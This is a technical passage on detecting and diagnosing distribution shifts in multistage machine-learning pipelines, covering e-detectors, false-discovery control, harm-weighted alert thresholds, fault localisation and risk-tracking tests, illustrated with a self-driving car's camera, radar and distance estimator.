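where m is the highest value the score has reached so far. The price is high for a small system, because a score must reach about 8,100 before it counts as 100. With fewer than about 80 monitors, the divided threshold is faster even if every stage shifts at once.

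### Average run length and e-detectors

A lifelong limit on false alarms delays the detection of late shifts, so operators who can tolerate an occasional false alarm often set a minimum for the average run length (the mean wait for a false alarm) instead. Each added monitor also shortens this wait. Three independent monitors that each raise a false alarm about once in 1,000 trips will together raise one about every 333 trips.

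A rule can have a long average run length and still often alert early. For example, a rule that alerts on the first trip with probability one half, and otherwise on trip 1,999, has an average run length of 1,000.

A type of score called an e-detector rules this out. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define it as a non-negative score that starts at 0 and, without a shift, satisfies

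E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ, which is a moment chosen without knowledge of the future. In other words, the score may grow by up to one unit per observation on average. There are two common ways to build one:

M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) · L_t  (Shiryaev–Roberts)

M_t = max(M_(t−1), 1) · L_t  (CUSUM)

Here, L_t is the factor by which the latest observation multiplies a gambler's fortune. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds a new coin at every step, as Zhou and colleagues' monitor does. The CUSUM version tops up the fortune to one coin whenever it falls below that. In both, the evidence effectively restarts at each observation, so a long normal period does not delay the alert.

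Alerting when M_t ≥ b gives an average run length of at least b. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, adds that the probability of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. With a threshold of 1,000, for example, that probability is at most 5 per cent in the first 50 trips. At this threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts version triggers an alert within 16 trips of the shift if the classifier is always right after it, however long the car has driven normally before.

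E-detectors can also work without a model of the data. Shin and colleagues applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers' score differences, assuming only that no game ends with a gap of more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator can combine K monitors by averaging their e-detectors, provided that each is valid given the history of all K monitors. If the system alerts when this average reaches b, its average run length is at least b.

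### False discovery rate and family-wise error

Statisticians use two measures of how far an operator can trust a list of stages flagged as changed. The **family-wise error rate** is the probability that the list contains at least one stage that has not changed. The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of such stages in the list, counting an empty list as zero. If one of four listed stages has not changed, the share is 25 per cent. A stage counts as changed here if the distribution of its result has changed, even if the cause lies earlier in the pipeline.

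Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the worst-case false discovery rate and family-wise error rate are both one for any scheme with a finite average run length, even one that takes 10,000 observations on average to raise its first false alarm. If the average run length is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually, even if nothing ever changes. If the operator acts on that first alarm, every stage it flags is a false discovery.

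Most alerts may still be correct in practice, since the worst case is a system that never shifts. But an error rate calculated for a fixed date is a poor guide to the error rate at the moment of an alert. In one simulation without shifts, Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran an older method that keeps the false discovery rate at 5 per cent on any date chosen in advance. When the method first reported a shift, the rate was 91 per cent.

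The result does not apply to a scheme that limits false alarms over its whole lifetime, because such a scheme will probably never raise one, which makes its average run length infinite. The choice is therefore between slow detection of late shifts and an error rate that grows with time.

### Error over patience

For operators who choose the second option, Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to measure how fast the error grows. Their **error over patience** is the largest possible value of

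(error rate when the operator stops) / (expected number of observations until then),

taken over all possible shifts and all stopping rules with a finite expected duration. If it is at most α, an operator who monitors for B observations on average has an error rate of at most αB. To keep the error rate below q, the operator sets α = q/B.

Suppose the operator of the car with four monitors reviews them after at most 1,000 trips, about a year at three trips a day. For an error rate of 5 per cent, α is 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Dandapanthula and Ramdas offer two ways to turn the four e-detector scores into a list of changed stages.

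The stricter one, **e-d-Bonferroni**, lists every stage whose score reaches K/α, which is 80,000 here. It limits the expected number of false discoveries.

The other, **e-d-BH**, is named after the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg and limits the false discovery rate. It ranks the scores and looks for the largest r such that the r-th highest score is at least K/(αr), then lists the top r stages. The highest score must reach 80,000 to list one stage, the second-highest must reach 40,000 to list two, and the lowest must reach 20,000 to list all four. With scores of 60,000, 45,000, 3,000 and 200, e-d-Bonferroni lists nothing and e-d-BH lists the first two stages.

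The lower thresholds are safe because each mistake makes up a smaller share of a longer list. In a list of N stages, each stage listed by mistake adds 1/N to the false share. Its score M is at least K/(αN), so 1/N is at most αM/K. Without a shift, each of the K scores has an expected value of at most E[τ], so the expected false share is at most αE[τ].

The choice between error over patience and a lifelong limit depends on when the shift begins. With error over patience, a threshold of 80,000 gives a delay of about 87 trips at 75 per cent accuracy, however long the car drove normally beforehand. A lifelong 5 per cent limit across the four monitors, with the restarts that Liu and colleagues proposed, would take about 41 trips to detect a shift on the first day, but about 120 for one that begins after 1,000 trips. Error over patience is the better choice for a system that runs normally for months,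 as long as the operator accepts that doubling the monitoring time doubles the permitted error.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed data over 400 observations, again with an error rate of 5 per cent. In some runs, the means of 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at observation 101. The table compares their procedures with separate monitors whose thresholds account for the monitoring time but not the number of streams.

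| Procedure | Threshold | Runs without shift that had a false alarm | Delay until 80% of 10 shifted streams are listed | Delay until 80% of 50 shifted streams are listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 800,000 | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 800,000/r | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

The separate monitors are the fastest, but they almost always raise a false alarm. Between the other two, e-d-BH gains most when many streams shift, because each stream on the list lowers the threshold for the next. In a pipeline with four monitors, that threshold can fall by at most a factor of four, which saves about 11 trips at 75 per cent accuracy. The simulation also gave the monitors the size of the shift, which an operator rarely knows in advance.

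Another of their experiments shows how long it takes to identify the shifted streams. They tuned several procedures to an average run length of about 1,000 observations on 50 streams, then shifted 25 of them by 0.4 standard deviations. A procedure that adds up the evidence from all streams raised its alarm after 8 observations on average, and e-d-BH after 27. With only five shifted streams, the averages were 37 and 44. Pooling therefore helps most when a shift affects much of the system, as a camera fault may in a pipeline.

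### Dividing the alert budget by harm

So far, every monitor has received the same share of the permitted false alarms, but some stages can do more damage than others. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to one. A monitor with share w_k gets a threshold of 100/w_k, which keeps the total at 1 per cent. Halme and Koivunen describe the same method for logarithmic scores, where a stream with weight p has the threshold b − ln p. An operator can set the shares in four steps.

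1. **Estimate the harm of a late alert.** For each monitor, the operator multiplies the yearly probability of the shifts that it should detect by the expected harm per trip until the alert. Call the result h_k. Only the ratios between monitors matter.

2. **Measure how fast each score grows.** The rehearsal on stored trips gives the average rise in the logarithm of the score per trip after a shift, g_k.

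3. **Calculate the shares.** The expected harm from delays is roughly the sum of h_k · ln(100/w_k) / g_k over all monitors. It is smallest when each share is proportional to h_k/g_k. A slow monitor therefore deserves a larger share than a fast one that guards against the same harm.

4. **Fix the shares before deployment.** If the operator moves budget to whichever score happens to be rising, the guarantee no longer holds. Choe and Ramdas make the same point about the weights in an average.

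Suppose that the car's four monitors are equally fast and 75 per cent accurate, and that the operator puts the harms in the ratio 12 : 5 : 2 : 1. The radar comparison comes first because the cancelling errors it can detect may stop the car from braking. The brake command comes last because the other monitors should usually react first.

| Monitor | Share | False alarm probability | Threshold | Trips until the alert |
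|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reading given radar distance | 60% | 0.60% | 167 | 39 |
| Boxes and detector confidence | 25% | 0.25% | 400 | 46 |
| Distance class probabilities | 10% | 0.10% | 1,000 | 53 |
| Brake command | 5% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 59 |

With equal shares, every monitor would take about 46 trips to raise an alert. Weighted by harm, the average delay falls only from 46 to 43 trips. Doubling a monitor's share brings its alert forward by only about five trips, so rough estimates of harm are good enough. Improving a classifier from 75 to 80 per cent accuracy would shorten the delay more, by about 13 trips at a threshold of 400.

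If one monitor's false alarms cost more than another's, for example because they take more staff time, the operator can limit the total expected cost of false alarms instead of their total probability. Each monitor's false alarm probability should then be proportional to h_k/g_k divided by the cost of one of its false alarms.

The same budget can cover the monthly batch tests recommended earlier for the radar comparison and the brake command. Spread over 60 tests in five years, the radar comparison's 0.6 per cent comes to 0.01 per cent per test. With 400 trips a month, as before, and the normal disagreement rate of 2 per cent, the test should raise an alert at 21 or more disagreements. With an equal share of the budget, the limit would be 22. A shift that increases the disagreement rate to 12 per cent produces about 48 disagreements a month, so the test would almost certainly detect it in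 the first full month with either limit.

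## Finding the stage at fault after an alert

After an alert, the operator knows that one recorded quantity has changed, but not which part of the system needs attention. If the car's distance readings shift, the cause may be the distance estimator, the detector before it, the camera, or just heavier traffic.

### Inherited changes and a stage's own changes

A trained network that nobody has modified is a fixed function. Given the same boxes, the distance estimator returns the same class today as last year, unless it makes random choices. The distribution of its readings is

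Q(I_2 = i) = Σ_b P(I_2 = i | I_1 = b) Q(I_1 = b),

where b runs over all possible lists of boxes. The first factor describes the estimator and the second describes what it receives. If only the second has changed, the estimator has **inherited** the change. If the first has changed, the change is the estimator's own, and that has few possible causes: a software update, a new setting, failing hardware, or a side input, meaning anything the stage uses besides the previous stage's result.

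*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for business software. If a company's customers become less active only because more of them are young, the activity figures reflect a change in the population. If a failed job fills the activity table with empty values, the data pipeline itself has changed. The paper's maps show model versions and the freshness of data as separate nodes, because either can change a stage's output while its main input stays the same.

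When a pipeline's stages are frozen and have no side inputs, every shift in their outputs is inherited from the sensor input. Finding where the distribution first changed therefore doesn't help an engineer decide what to repair, because the answer is always the input. It is more useful to find where the errors begin, which can be at a later stage.

Suppose the car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A vehicle 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 pixels tall in the image. At night the detector draws a box only 30 pixels tall around the lit part, and the estimator, applying its usual rule, places the vehicle at 50 metres. The distribution of the images changed first and the detector made the first error, but the alert may come from the monitor on the distance readings.

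The operator can often tell whether a stage has changed by replaying it. This requires a stored sample of the stage's recent inputs and outputs, and a copy of the version that produced the reference data. The operator runs the copy on those inputs and compares its outputs with the stored ones, allowing for the tiny differences that rounding on parallel hardware can cause. If the outputs match, the change came from the stage's inputs; otherwise, the stage or one of its side inputs has changed. Replay is harder when a supplier doesn't share the model, and harder still in language model agents, whose stages make random choices.

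Many data pipelines store lineage, a record of the sources and transformations behind each feature, which can also shorten the search. Leest and colleagues note that engineers can use lineage to find the table or pipeline run that introduced a problem, but not to determine how the problem affects the model.

### Reading the order of the alerts

Hindy and colleagues diagnose a shift by checking which monitor raises an alert first. The designer decides in advance which quantity each kind of problem should disturb most, and applies a recency test to that quantity. For the taxiing aircraft, the designer tests the camera images to detect a degraded sensor and the deviations from the centreline to detect a new environment. The operator then chooses a repair that fits the diagnosis.

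Their first experiment used 1,000 simulated taxiing runs at one airport, 800 of them for training. In one kind of trial, the researchers distorted the images a little more with every run. In another they switched to 200 runs at New York's Kennedy airport, and in a third they changed nothing. They repeated the experiment 100 times and stopped a trial if 200 runs passed without an alert. The diagnosis was right in every trial with a shift, and neither monitor raised an alert in the trials without one.

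In a later experiment with the docking robot on its granite table, Hindy and colleagues recorded 30 approaches from each of two starting points about a metre apart, and treated the second starting point as the new environment. They simulated the degraded sensor by adding noise to images they had already recorded. The table lists the average number of steps before the alert, with a conformal martingale for comparison.

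| System | Shift | Recency test | Conformal martingale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft | Degraded images | 14.92 | 38.10 | 2.6 |
| Simulated aircraft | New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 | 2.9 |
| Docking robot | Degraded images | 23.45 | 31.9 | 1.4 |
| Docking robot | New starting point | 18.20 | 58.3 | 3.2 |

According to the paper's introduction, the method finds the cause up to five times faster than earlier work, but the largest speedup in the paper's tables is 3.2 times. The paper also doesn't report how long the other monitor took in the robot experiment, so that experiment is evidence of speed more than of correct diagnosis.

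In the most informative of these experiments, the researchers added a third monitor to the aircraft, for brightness. To build it, they put a test on every intermediate layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and kept the layer that reacted fastest when they dimmed the images. They then ran all three monitors on each kind of shift.

| Shift | Image monitor | Deviation monitor | Brightness monitor | Matching monitor first |
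|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | 15.51 | 26.15 | no alert | 100% |
| New airport | 22.72 | 16.41 | no alert | 100% |
| Brightness halved | 22.98 | 28.75 | 17.72 | 89% |

The 89 per cent figure is probably slightly too high, since the researchers used the same kind of shift to choose the layer and to test it. Even so, all of these alerts came well before the simulated aircraft left the runway. Without a repair, that happened after about 105 runs with degraded images, 85 at the new airport and 120 with dimmed images.

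The other monitors raised alerts later because the shift spread. Dimming also changes the images, and poor images eventually disturb the estimated deviations. An operator who first looks at the system after 40 runs will usually find two or three monitors above their thresholds, and needs the alert dates to make sense of them.

The whole pattern of alerts is more informative than the first alert alone. In 11 per cent of the dimming trials, the image monitor raised the first alert, which would have suggested a degraded sensor. But the brightness monitor never reacted to degraded images, so an operator who waited a few more runs for its alert could have corrected the diagnosis.

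The order of alerts reflects how easily each monitor detects the change, so the first alert may not come from the stage at fault. At the new airport, the deviation monitor alerted first, although by the data processing inequality the images contain at least as much evidence of the change as the deviations that a network estimates from them. It did so because two numbers are easier for a small classifier to learn from than a whole picture. The operator therefore has to rehearse known shifts beforehand to learn which order each cause produces. A cause that nobody rehearsed will also trigger some monitor first, and the diagnosis will then be wrong.

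Chance also affects the order of the alerts. For a recency classifier that is right 75 per cent of the time, the average delay is 35 trips, with a standard deviation of about 20. If two stages shift equally and their classifiers err independently, either monitor can alert first, and at three trips a day the alerts can easily be a week apart. With a very obvious shift, both monitors may alert at the same time, because no recency test can alert before trip 13.

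Estimating when each change began can help match the alert to an event, such as a software release or a replaced windscreen. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) shows how to compute, after an alert, a set of possible starting times. If the alert was not false, the set contains the true starting time with a probability of at least 1 − α − β, where the operator chooses α and β. These estimates rarely identify the stage at fault, since every trip passes through all the stages and a shift usually reaches them on the same day.

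Naming the wrong cause is a different error from a false alarm, and the threshold of 100 limits only false alarms. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022) defines the missing quantity as

Pr(the procedure names a cause other than i | cause i is real and the alert is not false).

In Hindy and colleagues' experiment, it was 11 per cent for the dimmed images. The min-CuSum, the classical counterpart of their method, keeps one CUSUM score per suspected change and identifies the change whose score first crosses its threshold. According to *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum* (2023), its detection delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of suspected changes. For rival procedures designed for diagnosis, computation grows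 with the square of that number. But this theory assumes a finite list of possible changes, and no complete list exists for a pipeline in use.

The figures of 89 and 100 per cent are a weak basis for extrapolating far, because in the experiments behind them Hindy and colleagues compared at most three monitors and tested only shifts for which they had built a monitor.

### Removing what a stage inherited

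Manufacturers faced this problem long before machine learning. When a product passes through a series of operations, a mistake in one affects measurements at later operations but not at earlier ones. Asadzadeh, Aghaie and Yang (2008), in *Monitoring and Diagnosing Multistage Processes*, call this the cascade property and review the control charts that engineers designed for it. The basic idea is to predict each stage's result from its input and monitor only the difference between the predicted and actual results.

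*A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) traces the idea to Mandel's regression chart of 1969, which followed a varying average instead of a constant one. Zhang developed it into the **cause-selecting chart** in the 1980s, and Hawkins into **regression-adjusted charts** in the early 1990s. For a measurement X from the earlier stage and Y from the later one, the engineer fits

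Y = β₀ + β₁X + error

on data from normal operation, and then charts the residual z = Y − Ŷ, where Ŷ is the prediction for the current X. Zhang set the alert limits at three estimated standard deviations on either side of zero. A second chart tracks X itself.

Suppose a fleet operator records two figures each week. X is the percentage of sampled moments with a tall box around the nearest vehicle, and Y is the percentage of "near" readings. In normal weeks X averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the regression gives Y = 1 + 0.9X with a residual standard deviation of 0.5. The limits are then 4 and 16 for X and ±1.5 for the residual. Now consider three unusual weeks.

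| Week | X | Y | Predicted Y | Residual | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 0.3 | Change before the estimator |
| B | 10 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | Change in the estimator |
| C | 18 | 14.0 | 17.2 | −3.2 | Both |

An ordinary chart of Y alone would have limits of about 4.4 and 15.6. It would raise an alert in week A, when the estimator is working as before, but not in weeks B and C, when the estimator's behavior has changed.

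Adjusting for the wrong variable can make the wrong stage look faulty. Hawkins's rule, as Asadzadeh and colleagues report it, is to adjust a variable only for others that its own faults don't affect. In a pipeline, this means adjusting a stage only for earlier ones. Suppose the operator breaks the rule and predicts the boxes from the readings. In week B, 13 per cent of the readings are "near", so the prediction is 13.1 per cent tall boxes. The actual figure is 10 per cent, almost six standard deviations lower, so the chart signals a fault in the detector although only the estimator has changed.

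Fitting the regression on limited data can also raise the false alarm rate, even while the average wait for a false alarm gets longer. A chart with known parameters and these limits raises a false alarm on about 0.27 per cent of points, or once in 370. In their review, Asadzadeh and colleagues describe simulations with estimated parameters in which the average wait rose to about 525 points, and others in which the false alarm rate rose to 0.6 per cent. Both can happen because a few charts run for a very long time without a false alarm, which pulls up the average. They recommend a large reference sample and wider limits that account for the uncertainty of the fit.

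For a learned stage, regression is a poor substitute for replay because it approximates the stage's rule with a straight line, whereas replay recovers the rule exactly. The charts are useful when replay isn't possible, for instance with a supplier's model or with physical parts of the system, such as brakes, that have no copy to rerun.

If the operator has an independent measurement of the truth, even an imperfect one, adjustment can also show where errors begin in learned stages, which replay cannot do. In the car, the radar measures the distance that the detector and the estimator are jointly supposed to recover. One chart can compare the height of each box with the height expected at the radar's distance, and another can compare the estimator's reading with the box. For the vehicle at night, the radar measures 30 metres, so the box should be 50 pixels tall, but it is only 30, a residual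 of −20 pixels. The estimator's reading is normal for a 30-pixel box, so the second residual is zero.

| Cause | Box height given radar distance | Reading given box |
|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Boxes too small at night | Changed | Unchanged |
| Faulty update of the estimator | Unchanged | Changed |
| Faulty radar | Changed | Unchanged |

In the first row, the charts show that the shift harms neither stage. In the second, they rule out a fault in the estimator. The charts can't distinguish the second row from the fourth without a third source of information. They compare vehicles of similar size, so a motorway full of lorries would need a separate regression.

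Noise in the logged input weakens the method, because regression on a noisy variable underestimates that variable's effect. If the recorded share of tall boxes contains a random error of one percentage point, for example, the fitted slope falls from 0.9 to 0.72. When heavier traffic raises the share of tall boxes from 10 to 18 per cent, the "near" readings rise by 7.2 points, but the regression predicts only 5.8. The remaining 1.4 points look like a fault in the estimator. The weekly chance of a false signal about the estimator rises from 0.3 to about 7 per cent, even with the wider limits that the noise requires. Recording only a summary of the boxes, such as their average height, can cause the same problem.

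Charting every stage separately doesn't avoid these difficulties either. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) warns that standard charts on each stage's raw output can have unsatisfactory error rates when run together. It cites Xiang and Tsung, who instead model each stage and chart the model's forecast errors.

When two stages change at once, the operator may want to know how much each contributed. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) starts from the reference period and replaces one mechanism at a time with its current version. Suppose the estimator used to read every tall box as "near", but after an update it does so for only 80 per cent of them. Meanwhile, traffic has raised the share of tall boxes from 10 to 20 per cent, so the share of "near" readings has risen from 10 to 16 per cent.

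| Order of replacement | Due to traffic | Due to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic first | +10 | −4 |
| Update first | +8 | −2 |
| Average | +9 | −3 |

Each mechanism's contribution depends on the order in which the mechanisms are replaced, and the choice of any single order is arbitrary. Shapley values, which Mougan and colleagues used for explanations, solve this by averaging over all orders. Two mechanisms have only two orders, but ten have more than three million, so larger systems need shortcuts.

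In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest and colleagues propose applying such an attribution in steps. The first step identifies the responsible subsystem, and therefore the team to call. The second looks for the faulty component within that subsystem. If it finds none, the last step looks for an outside explanation, such as a holiday or a service outage. The source may still remain undetermined, because an unknown outside influence and an undiscovered internal fault would look the same in the data. The paper illustrates the procedure with scenarios and leaves its evaluation to future work.

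### Cross-checking the components

When several components measure the same thing, their disagreements can show which of them is wrong, but this takes more than one comparison. If the camera detects two obstacles and the radar detects three, either could be the one that is wrong. Adding a laser scanner (lidar) allows three comparisons, and the natural rule is to look for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed comparison.

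| What happened | Camera–radar | Camera–lidar | Radar–lidar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses an obstacle | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera |
| Camera and lidar both miss it | Fail | Pass | Fail | Radar |
| All three miss it | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

The rule works when faults are few and independent. In the second row it points to the only sensor that is right.

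In the 1960s, computer engineers studied how to find the faulty processors in a group that test one another. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applied the theory to self-driving cars. They begin with five processors in a ring, each of which tests the next. Working processors give correct verdicts, and faulty ones may give any verdict. Suppose that processor 5 finds a fault in processor 1, processor 1 finds one in processor 2, and the other three tests pass. If at most one processor is faulty, it must be processor 1. If two may be faulty, processor 2 could be working or broken, because only processor 1 tested it, and processor 1 is faulty. In general, to identify up to t faults with certainty, the system needs at least 2t + 1 processors, and at least t others must test each one.

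In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone extended this to components that do different jobs. Their **diagnostic graph** links every possible fault to the tests it might cause to fail. They applied it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, running in a simulator. They monitored four modules: obstacle detectors for lidar, camera and radar, and a fusion module that merges their results. Each module's output can have three kinds of error: an obstacle may be missing or imaginary, more than 2.5 metres out of place, or in the wrong class. The four outputs form six pairs, and comparing each pair for each kind of error gives 18 tests.

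The researchers tried several ways of getting from test results to faults. One looks for the smallest explanation, as in the table above. Another, a factor graph, treats the tests as fallible. For each fault i in a test's scope it uses a detection probability d_i and a false alarm probability a_i, so that

Pr(the test passes) = Π (1 − d_i) over the faults present × Π (1 − a_i) over the faults absent.

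If a test covers two faults, each with d = 0.9 and a = 0.02, and only one is present, the test still passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10 per cent. The program learns the values of d and a from simulated drives with known faults, then searches for the most probable combination of faults.

The data came from ten scenarios at different times of day and in different weather. They included an overturned lorry, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds. The table shows how often each method correctly determined whether a given fault was present.

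| Method | Faults in outputs | Faults in modules |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Smallest explanation | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Fixed ranking of sensors | 94.7% | 85.6% |

The last method is a simple baseline that, when two outputs disagree, assigns the fault to the one the designers consider less reliable. They rank the radar as most reliable and the camera as least. The baseline was better than the factor graph at identifying faulty modules but raised more false alarms.

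These accuracies overstate performance, because most faults are absent most of the time and every correct "absent" counts. Antonante and colleagues also report that the factor graph had a recall of 67 per cent, meaning it missed a third of the real faults, and a precision of 85 per cent. Its accuracy at the easier task of detecting whether anything was wrong was 77 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the simple rule that any failed test means a fault. The factor graph sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm. An operator can use the simple rule to raise the alert and the factor graph to interpret it.

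The 83 per cent figure for modules also doesn't measure how well the method finds the origin of an error. In the experiment, a module counted as faulty whenever its output contained any error. If the camera and lidar miss an obstacle and the fusion module correctly merges their results, the fusion module counts as faulty too. The graph can include rules about how errors spread from one module to the next, but the experiment's labels don't separate inherited errors from a module's own.

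The theoretical guarantees depend on how reliable the tests are. If a test always fails when at least one of its faults is present, the Apollo graph can identify up to five simultaneous faults with certainty. If a test may pass when all of its faults are present, as when two sensors miss the same obstacle, the number drops to three. If a test may also pass when only some of them are present, the number is zero. The researchers made this weakest assumption when they searched for the smallest explanation, because such tests are the easiest to build in practice. Those results therefore have no theoretical guarantee.

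They also offer a statistical guarantee that works with any method. With probability 1 − δ, the expected number of wrong judgements is at most

(average number observed on n samples) + N √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where N is the number of possible faults. For the 12 output faults and 1,650 samples, the second term is 0.4 at 95 per cent confidence. But the formula assumes independent samples, and moments 0.3 seconds apart in the same ten scenarios are far from independent.

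A final scenario, absent from the monitor's training data, shows that cross-checks can identify a faulty output but can miss a fault when the compared sensors make the same error. A deer crosses the road in front of the simulated car, which is driving at about 30 km/h. The radar detects the deer but the camera does not, so their comparison fails, and the factor graph correctly identifies the camera's output as faulty 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needs only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and the lidar should both detect it, but neither does. Because their outputs match, no test fails, and the alarm ends while the car is still heading for the deer. The alarm returns when the deer is back in the radar's view.

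In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came on average 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. A system that brakes on the first alarm would have avoided the deer each time, but one that waits for an uninterrupted alarm might not have. Antonante and colleagues suggest a better test that accounts for an obstacle being unlikely to vanish when it leaves a sensor's view.

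These checks each cover a single moment, so they detect errors but not shifts. They become useful after a shift alert if the operator keeps a count of how often each component is identified as faulty. If the graph identified the camera as faulty on 2 per cent of trips last year and does so on 12 per cent now, errors have increased in the camera or its detector.

If no other sensor measures the same thing, a component can still serve as its own reference. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, alter an input in a way that should not matter much and check whether each component's output stays within set rules. After adding artificial fog to an image, for example, a detector may lose some objects but should not find new ones. They applied the method to a railway inspection system made of several networks. They warn against assigning the fault to the first component that breaks a rule, since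 an earlier one may have made a subtle error that no rule covers. Their alternative is a score for each component:

FC_i = (failed tests in which component i breaks its rules) / (all failed tests),

where a test fails if any component breaks a rule. This score doesn't remove inherited errors either. Suppose the car fails 100 such tests, the detector breaks its rules in 60, and the estimator does so in 70, including 55 in which it received bad boxes. The estimator gets the higher score, 0.7 against 0.6, although it caused only 15 of its 70 failures. The score is a measure of how often a component is involved in failures, which is a reason to inspect it but not proof that it started them.

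### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Needs | Can establish | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored inputs and outputs, a copy of the old version | Whether a stage has changed | The log omits a side input |
| Order of alerts | A monitor and a rehearsal for each suspected cause | Which known cause fits best | The cause is new, or several monitors react equally fast |
| Adjustment for inputs | Matched records from neighbouring stages, or a measure of the truth | Whether a change is inherited, or where errors begin | The records are noisy, or the adjustment uses later stages |
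| Cross-checks | Several components that measure the same thing | Which output is probably wrong | Components make the same mistake |

Suppose the monitor on the car's distance class probabilities has raised an alert. The operator can start with the evidence that is easiest to get, the dates of any other alerts, which are already in the log. These dates may match a shift that the operator has rehearsed. A match suggests a cause but does not confirm it.

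The operator then replays recent boxes through the old estimator. If the results don't match, the estimator or one of its side inputs has changed, and the release log will probably show when. If they all match, the change was already in the boxes, and the operator next compares box heights with radar distances. If that relationship is the same as before, the cause is probably a change in traffic, and the detector is no worse than it was. If the relationship has changed, the remaining possible causes are the camera, the detector and the radar.

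More statistics on these two sources won't show whether the fault is in the radar or in one of the other two, but a person can find out by looking at stored images in which the box and the radar disagree. Twenty images should be enough to see whether the boxes cover the whole vehicle. If they do, the radar is probably at fault. If the boxes are too small and the images are sharp but dark, the camera is working and the errors begin in the detector.

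## Deciding what to do after an alert

The operator can see from twenty images that the detector draws some boxes too small at night, but not how often this makes the car brake wrongly. If that almost never happens, it is better to leave the detector alone, because retraining costs money and can introduce new errors.

### Tests that track risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for harm directly. They call a shift harmful if it raises the model's **risk**, its expected loss, by more than a tolerance ε_tol that the user chooses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The test computes an upper confidence limit U for the risk on the reference data, and a lower limit L_t for the average risk over the first t labelled observations in deployment. It raises an alert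 as soon as

L_t > U + ε_tol.

U is correct with probability at least 1 − δ_S, and all the L_t are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ_T. Without a harmful shift, the test can raise an alert only if one of these limits is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

The method assumes independent observations, a loss with a known maximum, and true labels, which may arrive late. It assumes nothing about the type of shift, so it also covers pure concept shifts, which monitors on the intermediate stages cannot detect. The labelled cases must be a random sample, because an operator who gets labels only from accident reports would greatly overestimate the error rate.

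It is hard to judge by eye whether a shift does harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean MNIST digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line, or moved slightly within the image. Moving the digit looks like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the network. In a similar test with photographs and three strengths of artificial fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

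L_t refers to the average since monitoring began, so a long normal period can hide harm. Suppose the car makes wrong braking decisions on 1 per cent of its first 1,000 trips and 10 per cent of later trips, and the operator tolerates 3 per cent. The average takes another 286 trips to pass 3 per cent, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. The operator can avoid this problem by starting the risk test only after a distribution alert. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers a version of the test for harmful shifts that begin late. Its expected delay is shorter when the risk has risen more.

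### Estimating harm without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's errors. On labelled reference data they choose a threshold above which a prediction counts as a warning, then monitor the share of inputs with warnings. The second model can be quite inaccurate. In experiments on four tabular datasets, it explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in the errors, yet fewer than a fifth of its warnings were wrong on the reference data, and almost always fewer than a quarter after a shift. The warnings caught between 40 and 90 per cent of the large errors.

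The false alarm guarantee rests on the assumption that wrong warnings do not become more common after a shift. The share of inputs with warnings is at most

(share of large errors) + (share of wrong warnings),

so if the second term has not grown, a big enough rise in warnings means that large errors have become more common. The car could break this assumption at night. If the second model has learned that dark images are difficult, it will give warnings for all of them, including those that the detector handles well.

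*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* trains the last layer of a network to produce many plausible versions of the same classifier, and records how often the most deviant version disagrees with the main one. The monitor raises an alert if this rate is unusually high on new data. With batches of 50 images and a false alarm level of 10 per cent, it detected a harmful change of hospital in tissue images 99 per cent of the time. It detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs on which CIFAR-10 classifiers do worse, 74 per cent of the time. With only ten images, these detection rates fell to 89 and 40 per cent. On hospital records where a model's performance had barely changed over several years, the monitor raised fewer unnecessary alerts than older methods.

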